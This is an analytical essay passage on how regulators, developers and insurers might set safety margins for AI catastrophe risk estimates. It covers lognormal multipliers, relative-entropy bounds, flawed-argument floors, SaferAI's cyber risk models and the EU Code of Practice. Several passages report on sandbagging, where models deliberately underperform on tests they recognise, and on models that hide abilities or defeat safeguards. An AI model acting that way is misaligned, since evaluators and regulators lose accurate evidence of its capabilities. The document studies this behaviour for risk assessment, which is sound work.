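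Whoever sets the multiplier must know the standard deviation, which for AI catastrophes must also be guessed. This uncertainty makes the necessary factor larger, as the European agency's document points out for chemicals. If an analyst thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude, the average is still one order of magnitude, but the factor needed for 95% cover rises from 44 to about 84.

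A government that cares only about expected harm doesn't need 95% cover, but it should use the average of the possible true probabilities instead of the central estimate. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, that average is about 14 times the central estimate. If a risk of one in a million might really be one in 100,000 or one in ten million, the higher possibility raises the average far more than the lower one reduces it.

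### A model that is almost right

A third method does not require anyone to know the shape of the error. It asks how wrong an estimate could be if the risk model is close to the truth but not exact. *Relative entropy* is a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge. For a single event to which the model gives probability *p* and whose true probability is *q*, the smallest relative entropy that allows this difference is

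*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Glasserman and Xu (2014) provide the general method. They start from a baseline model, set a limit on the relative entropy, and find the distribution within that limit that makes the risk estimate most wrong. For a single event, this means finding the largest *q* for which the formula stays within the limit. With a limit of 0.01, the results are:

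| Probability in the model | Largest possible true probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14.5% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 38 |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | nearly 1,600 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | nearly 800,000 |

A multiplier of three would be enough for the bank's 1% event but far too small for the one-in-a-million event. The limit of 0.01 is also tight enough that data would often not reveal the difference. If the true probability of the one-in-a-million event were 0.16% a day, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of not seeing it in 250 days of records.

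In the lower rows of the table, the model's probability falls a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, but the largest possible true probability only halves. A small departure from the model can raise the probability of any very rare event to about 1 in 1,000, almost regardless of its probability under the model.

These are worst cases because the calculation concentrates the whole permitted difference on one event, which real errors are unlikely to do. A bell curve with a standard deviation 10% larger than the model's is about equally far from the model, but it makes a one-in-a-million extreme only about eight times as likely. The ratio also depends on the limit someone chooses. Lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the ratio for the one-in-a-million event from nearly 1,600 to about 230, and no data support either value for an AI risk model.

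The method can also fail to give a usable answer. *Measuring Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszar, 2013) proposes measuring a portfolio's model risk by the largest expected loss over a set of plausible distributions like this one. If losses follow a power law with no upper limit, and relative entropy defines the set, that largest expected loss is infinite. Moving a small amount of probability to a loss of size *x* adds relative entropy in proportion to the logarithm of *x*, but adds expected loss in proportion to *x*. A tiny change to the model can therefore make the expected loss arbitrarily large if *x* is large enough. An analyst can avoid this by capping the loss, but the answer then depends on the cap.

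### When the argument itself may be flawed

A risk model may also be wrong in a way that has nothing to do with closeness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, begin with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report, they argue, has really given the probability of the catastrophe *if its reasoning is sound*. A reader who wants the actual probability has to add the other possibility:

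P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, the reasoning looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a serious flaw, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure and nearly all of the total.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one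 piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A multiplier of four would have covered the error at Castle Bravo but not the one in Kelvin's estimate, which was too low by a factor of more than 100.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Before the American particle collider RHIC opened, physicists calculated that the chance it would produce a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the calculated risk. They also cite a flaw that other researchers found after the collider had been running for five years. The physicists had used the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety without considering whether anyone could have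 observed the alternative. This example is weaker than Ord and colleagues suggest, because Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow casts doubt on whether it was a flaw, and the corrected calculation gave an even lower risk.

Suppose an AI developer's risk model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Outside reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the argument behind this estimate has a serious flaw, such as a missing scenario, and that the yearly risk is 1% if it does. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, to the overall yearly risk. In the next table, the reviewers' two numbers stay fixed and the developer's estimate varies.

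| Developer's estimate | Total yearly risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.050% | 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.050% | 501 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.060% | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 1 |

No single multiplier fits all the ratios in this column. A factor of 500 would be right for the second row but far too small for the first, and in the last row it would give a probability of 500%. Adding 0.05% to the developer's estimate gives almost the right total in every row, so the suitable margin is a fixed amount added to the estimate, which also sets a floor for the total. The Basel Committee similarly sets a minimum of 0.03% for a borrower's probability of default, but a bank replaces a lower estimate with that minimum instead of adding it.

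A floor also changes what the developer should work on. Refining the risk model until it yields one in a billion still leaves the total at 0.05%. The developer can lower the total by making a flaw in the argument less likely, or by adding safeguards that limit the damage even if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues favour a second, independent argument for safety. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the floor falls to 1 in 40,000. They praise the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments: that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to behave dangerously, and that the survival of dense stars rules out the remaining cases. But two arguments by people with the same training and assumptions may share a flaw, just as separately written programs have failed on the same hard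 inputs.

### Is the floor only another guess?

The reviewers had no particular basis for their 5% and 1%. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. If the reviewers could defend any value from 1% to 10% for the chance of a flaw, and from 0.01% to 10% for the yearly risk if there is one, the floor could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

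Error rates in other fields give some evidence of how likely a risk argument is to be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for serious errors that someone notices, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations. These figures make it hard to believe that a long and novel risk argument has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw.

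There is no comparable evidence for how high the risk is if the argument is flawed. A reasonable starting point is the probability the reader would have given without the report, since a flawed argument leaves her with what she knew before. For AI, this does little to narrow the estimate, because the record since 2023 rules out only a yearly risk above 57%.

Ord and colleagues also apply the objection to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should be taken at face value. The remaining 10% chance that one in a million is correct still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure. This is a good reason not to believe the one in a billion, but it doesn't establish that one in a million is right. *Probing the Improbable* is most useful for rejecting extreme claims of safety. For example,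 the law paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis spoke of disaster probabilities below 10^−40, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

Flawed reasoning could also make a risk look too large. This hardly matters for a one-in-a-billion estimate, because nearly any alternative is higher, but the same formula lowers a high estimate. If a forecaster's argument implies a 10% risk but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is 8.2%. A regulator who adds a floor to every low estimate but never discounts a high one is applying the argument inconsistently.

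### Would large margins forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues limit their argument to very high stakes. They say an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, unlike the same extra chance of a house fire. They also answer the objection that, if no argument is ever certain, one could demand proof that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

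The reply about the pencil works less well for an activity with a conceivable route to disaster. Ord and colleagues' standard can be demanding in such cases, as their analysis of the Large Hadron Collider shows. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought that claiming so low a figure required a substantive argument, and they wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

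An opponent could fairly object that almost any new physics experiment would fail this test if somebody proposed an imaginative enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this worry under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger who threatens a large enough harm can extract money from anyone who multiplies harms by tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the problem does not arise for AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. That is true of many forecasters, but the objection still stands for a developer who claims a risk of one in a million and has a floor added to the claim.

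How large a margin should be depends on what it would prevent people from doing. If the factor of 100 rules out one food additive, a company can often use another. Aircraft designers accept the weight that a factor of 1.5 adds, but a factor of ten would make many aircraft too heavy to fly. Suppose a government will tolerate a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000 from an AI system, and the developer estimates one in a million. The system passes with a multiplier of 44, but with a floor of 0.05% it exceeds the limit by a factor of five. A second, independent argument would lower the total to about 1 in 40,000, and the system would then pass.

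### Are the probabilities fit for policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not use probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or by deducing it from a well-understood theory. Both are possible for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Extinction by AI has neither similar past events nor such a theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the experienced general forecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these figures differ by a factor of at least 100.

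They also argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, some by a factor of thousands. Yet an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to show from the outcomes that the first is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Similarly, if a regulator multiplies AI risk estimates by 44 when the right factor is one, nobody could detect the mistake from any realistic record of outcomes.

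Much of this argument is convincing. It is strongest against multiplying a made-up number, since a safety factor cannot make a guess as reliable as a measurement. It is weaker against using a multiplier for smaller catastrophes than for extinction, because a cyberattack that causes a billion dollars of damage has more in common with past events than human extinction does.

But a government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements. A government that does nothing and lets a company release a system behaves as if the risk were low enough, even if nobody has written down a number.

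Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is unequal. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so only those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. Someone who thinks the public has a right not to be exposed to a catastrophic risk without good evidence of safety would put the burden on the developer instead, and more careful estimation can't resolve that disagreement.

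### Rules that do not need a probability

Instead of restricting AI development, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether such policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. They should, because a measure that does no harm when the risk is negligible may be far too weak for a high one.

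Sometimes a government can check this without settling on a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly probability of the loss is above 1 in 5,000. If the experts' estimates run from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100, they disagree by a factor of 20 but should all support the safeguard. If it costs $200 million a year, it pays for itself only above 1 in 50, so none of them should support it. The decision depends on which expert is right only at a price in between, such as $20 million. The calculation still needs a range of estimates, and the true probability could fall outside that range if a scenario is missing. It also counts only money, so it works better for damaged computers than for deaths.

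Other rules use no probability at all. Toxicologists derive limits on food additives without calculating anyone's chance of harm. The World Health Organization defines an acceptable daily intake as one "without appreciable risk", and Martin and colleagues note that nobody has ever put a legally binding number on that phrase. The requirement that an airliner carry 1.5 times its limit load doesn't include a probability either. A rule for AI could likewise require a particular safeguard, or restrict what a system can reach, however low the developer's estimate of the risk. Such a rule doesn't depend on anyone calculating a one-in-a-million risk correctly. It can still be set at the wrong level, and the engineers who chose 1.5 had the advantage of seeing aircraft built to about that strength fly safely before they made it a requirement.

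## How are AI catastrophe risks estimated, and where does error enter?

Any rule that uses a probability needs somebody to estimate it. For AI, the most detailed estimates are about cyberattacks, because police forces and security companies have years of data on ordinary hacking. Data on attacks that used AI are much scarcer, so researchers start with the risk from hackers without AI and then estimate how much AI adds.

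### From a test score to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate AI risk in six steps, using a method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. First, they choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang that holds small companies' data to ransom. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep mainly those that are plausible, have been common in the past, and are likely to change if attackers use AI.

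Second, they break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected yearly loss. They break the probability of success down further by the steps an attack must complete.

Third, they estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers use little or no AI. They take the figures from incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews them. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three.

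Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected yearly loss is 50 × 20 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million.

Fourth, the researchers choose a measure of AI ability. For now this is a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks, which they rank by difficulty. Fifth, they ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could do the tasks only up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. If they decide that the AI system would lead to 75 gangs, 30 attempts each, a 4% success rate and $6 million of damage per successful attack, the expected loss becomes $540 million. None of the four quantities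 more than doubles, but their combined increases multiply the expected loss by 5.4.

Sixth, the researchers fit a curve to each expert's answers and combine the curves by *Monte Carlo simulation*. Many times over, a computer draws a random value from each curve and multiplies the values. This produces a range of possible expected losses, with a probability for each part of the range.

An expected annual loss is not enough to estimate the risk of catastrophe. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from 1,000 attacks that cost $1 million each, none of which would come near the single-incident threshold in California's law.

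### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. The best results in the paper, as of October 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. With AI at that level, the expected loss was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest relative increase was for the amateurs' emails. With AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks, the estimates were significantly higher still. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios.

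Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransom attacks on small companies. Of the 43 people the researchers approached, nine accepted, and the questionnaire could require 50 estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransom scenario, which the model also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the humans' estimates as with the model's. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but if the humans' were, the other eight results are probably too low.

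In two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason is that the language model expected current AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. Another is a side effect of the curve-fitting. For quantities such as damage, the fitted curve has an average of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, with an average of $5 million. Asked about attackers with AI, the language model raises the most likely value to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1 million to $4 million. The average falls to $2.5 million, so the expected loss halves even though the most likely value has risen by a quarter. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. They advise against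 using their exact numbers for decisions and think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which parts of an attack AI helps with most.

### An error of two, five times over

Much of the difficulty comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack. In a hypothetical attack on a power company, hackers must break into the office network, gain administrator rights, reach the computers that control the equipment, avoid detection, and do serious damage. If an analyst gives each step a 20% chance of success, the estimated chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

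| True probability of each step | Probability of all five | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 32 times lower |
| 20% | 0.032% | the same |
| 40% | 1.02% | 32 times higher |

If an estimate multiplies five probabilities, each wrong by a factor of two, the result is wrong by a factor of 32 only if all five errors go in the same direction. If each probability is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result is wrong by a factor of two in 62.5% of cases, eight in 31%, and 32 in 6%.

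Even these random errors don't cancel out. The average of 10% and 40% is 25%, so if the five errors are independent, the average product is 0.25⁵, or 0.098%, about three times the analyst's figure. If the five errors always go the same way, the average is 0.51%, 16 times her figure. A simulation should therefore keep each person's errors together. Murray and colleagues do this in part by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that a consistent optimist's low figures are multiplied together. But nobody can tell from the simulation whether every expert is too optimistic.

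Using fewer steps would reduce the compounding. An expert who knows how often state hackers get into company networks may also estimate that outcome better as a whole than by guessing at each stage. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts who estimate very small steps may each imagine a different attack, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. But smaller steps are easier to match with a benchmark, and they show where a defence would do most good.

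### One capability behind several steps

Suppose the analyst's 20% is correct for every step, but only as an average. There is a 20% chance that the hackers' AI system is skilled enough to run the attack, and then each step succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise each step succeeds 5% of the time. The overall figure for each step is still 20%, but the probability of completing all five is

0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 6.6%

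This is about 200 times the 0.032% she got by assuming independence. If the AI's skill affects only three of the five steps, the answer is 0.41%, or 13 times her figure.

The same mistake of assuming independence makes the risk look too high when there are alternative routes. If the hackers had five ways into a network and needed only one to work, the estimated chance of success would be 67%. With the same dependence on the AI's skill, the true figure would be 38%.

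SaferAI's researchers try to avoid the problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed, given the AI's benchmark performance and success at the previous step. If the experts in the example did not know how skilled the AI was, the correct answers would be 20%, 65%, 79%, 80% and 80%, because each success makes it more likely that the AI is skilled. Their product is 6.6%. But the error returns if an expert answers 20% every time because that is the right answer for each step considered alone. The method also leaves out some links between the four main quantities. For example, more gangs would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

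*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such links with larger *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probabilities of another. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. In the example, the AI's skill would be a node with arrows to all five steps. If the analyst enters a new test result showing that the AI is skilled, the probability of a successful attack rises from 6.6% to 33%. A result showing that it is not skilled lowers the probability to about one in three million. The calculation also works backwards, so if an attack has succeeded, the analyst can infer that the AI behind it was almost certainly skilled.

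The inputs are benchmark results, red-teaming, reports on real attacks and expert opinion. Analysts can treat an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations. If she puts an attacker's chance of success at 30% and her confidence is worth ten observations, her opinion counts as three successes in ten attempts. If real attackers then succeed in two out of 40 attempts, the combined estimate is five out of 50, or 10%. The output is a probability for each level of overall risk, such as "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable". A regulator could require an audit or a pause once the probability of "intolerable" passed a set threshold. Analysts can also change one input at a time to see which AI capability or defence affects the result most.

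This flexibility requires someone to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no node that depends on five other yes-or-no nodes needs 32 of them, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also has no loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other. It also doesn't determine what counts as intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

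### Bands instead of exact figures

These inputs are too uncertain to support a result as precise as 0.41%. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask instead for broad bands, such as a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors, where the starting point was parts such as pumps and valves. The AI version starts from a list of the system's capabilities, its subject knowledge and the things it can access. Assessors trace routes from these to possible harms, and work back from harms to the features of the system that could cause them.

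They combine this analysis with test results, expert opinion and any evidence from comparable systems already in use. For each risk, they choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, and write down their reasons and assumptions. The final product is a report card that brings together the estimates for all the risks. For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a formula, which Murray and colleagues quote:

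P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 1%, their product is 0.05%, which is in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Doubling all three gives 0.4%, which is only one band higher. Using bands therefore reduces the effect of small errors, but it also makes the estimate less precise. If a government's limit is 1 in 3,000, it cannot tell from an estimate in the first band whether the system complies.

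A systematic search for hazards should also find some scenarios that a modeller who starts with familiar attacks would miss. It cannot find every scenario, and Wisakanto and colleagues call for "ample buffer" to cover unforeseen risks.

### Which way the errors push

These methods share most of their sources of error, and not all of the errors make a risk look too small.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate |
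|---|---|
| Missing scenarios | Too low |
| Rare, enormous losses | Too low |
| Translating test scores into harm | Either way |
| Expert judgement | Either way |
| Assuming independence | Too low for steps that must all succeed, too high for alternative routes |
| Attackers who adapt | Too low |
| Defenders who adapt | Too high |
| Rapid change in AI | Usually too low |

SaferAI's models are likely to miss scenarios because their selection favours attacks that have been common. They also set the "leak" term to zero, though modellers normally include it to cover routes to harm they have not thought of. An entirely new kind of attack is especially hard to include, and a first AI catastrophe could well be one. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, for example, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it cannot give the number who might try with help from AI.

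Experts can easily leave rare, enormous losses out of an average. Suppose they estimate the average damage from a successful attack at $3 million but overlook the one attack in 1,000 that causes $10 billion. The true average is about $13 million. The curves that SaferAI fits to damage estimates also end at a maximum, so the simulation cannot produce a loss above it. Murray and colleagues think separate models for extreme losses would probably be more accurate.

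Test scores can overstate or understate an AI system's real-world ability. A system that solves hacking puzzles may fail against a real network with people defending it. But testers may fail to bring out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make the estimates from every risk model that relies on the tests too low at once, and could matter more than any other input. Some steps have no suitable benchmark, so the cyber models use scores from hacking tasks even for persuading an employee to click on a link.

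The nine human experts in the cyber study showed uneven judgement. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some whose guesses were far from the group's average barely widened their ranges, though they should have. The published data the experts relied on are also flawed, because victims often keep attacks secret and, as Jackson and colleagues note, industry reports may exaggerate a threat to increase demand for protection against it.

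Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, so a model that follows one fixed method of attack will underestimate the risk if attackers switch to a better one and overestimate it if defenders learn to block it. SaferAI's cyber models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can use the AI system as if it had no safeguards. Both choices raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues justify the first by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and the second by citing evidence that people can still get around safeguards.

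As AI improves, any risk estimate becomes out of date and is usually too low, although better AI also helps defenders. The researchers partly allow for this by estimating the risk from a system that completes every benchmark task. The benchmarks cannot distinguish between systems more capable than that, so a slightly more capable system and a far more capable one receive the same risk estimate.

### Can a lower bound set a limit?

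The September 2026 workshop report suggests that many current methods give only lower bounds. Such estimates are still useful for finding the main routes to harm and comparing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues consider them less suitable for setting limits or showing that a system is safe, which require an upper bound or a worst case.

A valid lower bound on risk can show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it meets the limit. Suppose the limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If the lower bound is 1 in 500, the system exceeds the limit, whatever the risk model has left out. If the lower bound is 1 in 10,000, the true risk could be above or below the limit.

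A lower-bound estimate is a problem for the usual way of applying a risk limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a procedure in which a company whose estimate is above the threshold adds safeguards and estimates the risk again, until the estimate is low enough. The company can then stop once it has dealt with the scenarios in its model, even if a scenario outside the model poses a larger risk. It may even benefit from omitting scenarios. If it models two separate scenarios, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,500, the total is about 1 in 750, which can be above the threshold when the estimate for one scenario alone would be below it.

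Current estimates are not strict lower bounds either. Modellers can also leave out new defences and assume that safeguards do nothing, so an estimate of 1 in 500 could be too high for the scenarios it covers. A real lower bound would require the more optimistic assumption at every doubtful point. An upper bound would require the more pessimistic assumption at each point, plus an allowance for missing scenarios. Multiplying the estimate by a fixed number is a poor way to make that allowance when the estimate is very small.

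The workshop report recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold but still put three safeguards in the same order, and a government with money for only one could then choose with some confidence. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a system's risk is below a limit, because if they all leave out the same scenario, their estimates will all be too low.

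## What margins do AI rules, developers and insurers use?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin by name. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the text. Companies that sign its safety chapter must judge whether each "systemic" risk from a model is acceptable, and must include a safety margin in that judgement. (Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause.) The margin has to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainty in:

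- the source of the risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, since testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong before;
- the safeguards, since somebody may get round them or switch them off.

The Code gives no size for the margin and no method for calculating one.

### A margin without a number

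A signatory first divides each risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, with at least one tier that its own model has not reached. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide what risk is acceptable. Around the time of release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The report must detail the margins and the foreseeable conditions in which the company's reasoning would no longer hold.

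The Code lets companies express risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, and words can't be multiplied by a safety factor. A cautious company can still treat a moderate risk as if it belonged in the next tier up, but the protection this adds depends on how wide the company made the tiers.

Parts of the margin could be quantified. A signatory must normally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, so a margin that must last until the next report would need to be a factor of about three. This is probably too large for a model that stays the same, because the trend compares successive new models.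 But signatories must also review their whole safety framework at least once a year, looking 12 months ahead, and the same trend gives a factor of eight over that period.

For safeguards, the margin should apply to the share of dangerous requests they let through. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests but 97% in real use, that two-point drop triples the share that succeeds.

The three allowances also have to be combined. If a factor of two is enough for each of them 95% of the time, the combined factor needed for the same 95% is 3.3 when the errors are lognormal and independent. It rises to eight if the errors are perfectly correlated, as they could be if a more capable model is also better at hiding its abilities and defeating its safeguards.

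The Code's phrase "historical accuracy of similar assessments" is the closest it comes to the backtesting that bank supervisors use. A company can compare what its testers found before release with what users later got the model to do, but it has no such history for its catastrophe estimates. The Code does not list missing scenarios among its examples, although its wording about the limitations of assessments is broad enough to include them.

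Leaving the number open is defensible because the drafters had no data for choosing one, and a single factor would suit some risks badly. But the company that chooses the margin benefits from a small one. Bank regulators dealt with the same conflict of interest by fixing a minimum multiplier and counting exceptions.

### What signatories have done with it

The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists 29 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Full enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

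Outsiders can learn little about the margins that signatories have applied in 2026, because the details go to the AI Office and companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only "as necessary". Practice also still seems to be developing. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could eventually show how far earlier tests had underestimated a model, and a company would need that evidence to set this part of its margin.

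A template from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, makes the margin depend on the level of uncertainty. METR (2025) based the template mainly on the Code and warns that it may not represent METR's view of an ideal framework. Developers who adopt it still have to decide how much margin to use for a given level of uncertainty.

### Alarms below the threshold

Most leading developers also publish safety frameworks that specify which AI abilities require which safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) dates version 3.0 to February 2026 and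 version 3.3 to 26 May.

Developers' safety frameworks have mostly set their margins as distances below a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, used early-warning tests with an alert level that a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the alert level is 40%. A model that improves by more than 20 percentage points between tests could become dangerous before any test triggers the alert, so the gap between the two levels must be at least as large as the biggest jump that can happen between tests.

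Developers can shrink that jump by testing more often. Anthropic formerly required a new assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully assessed. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. This threshold was easy to check, but a fourfold rise in compute doesn't correspond to any fixed rise in dangerous ability. Records of how much scores rose between past models would be better evidence for the size of the jump, but there are only a few, and the next jump may be larger than any of them.

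An alert level also assumes that the score reflects what the model can do. Testers therefore try to bring out its full ability by giving it, for example, better tools, more attempts or extra training. If such help raised earlier models' scores from 30% to 45%, a tester without time to provide it could add a similar allowance to a new model's score. This allowance corrects for ordinary oversights but not for deliberate underperformance, because the shortfall in the score then depends on what the model is hiding. Mehta cites research in which leading models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised.

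When tests are inconclusive, a developer can act as if the model had reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with the biological risks of ChatGPT agent two months later. This kind of margin doesn't require an estimate of how wrong the tests are. The developer applies the stricter safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe without them, so a false alarm results in some unnecessary protection.

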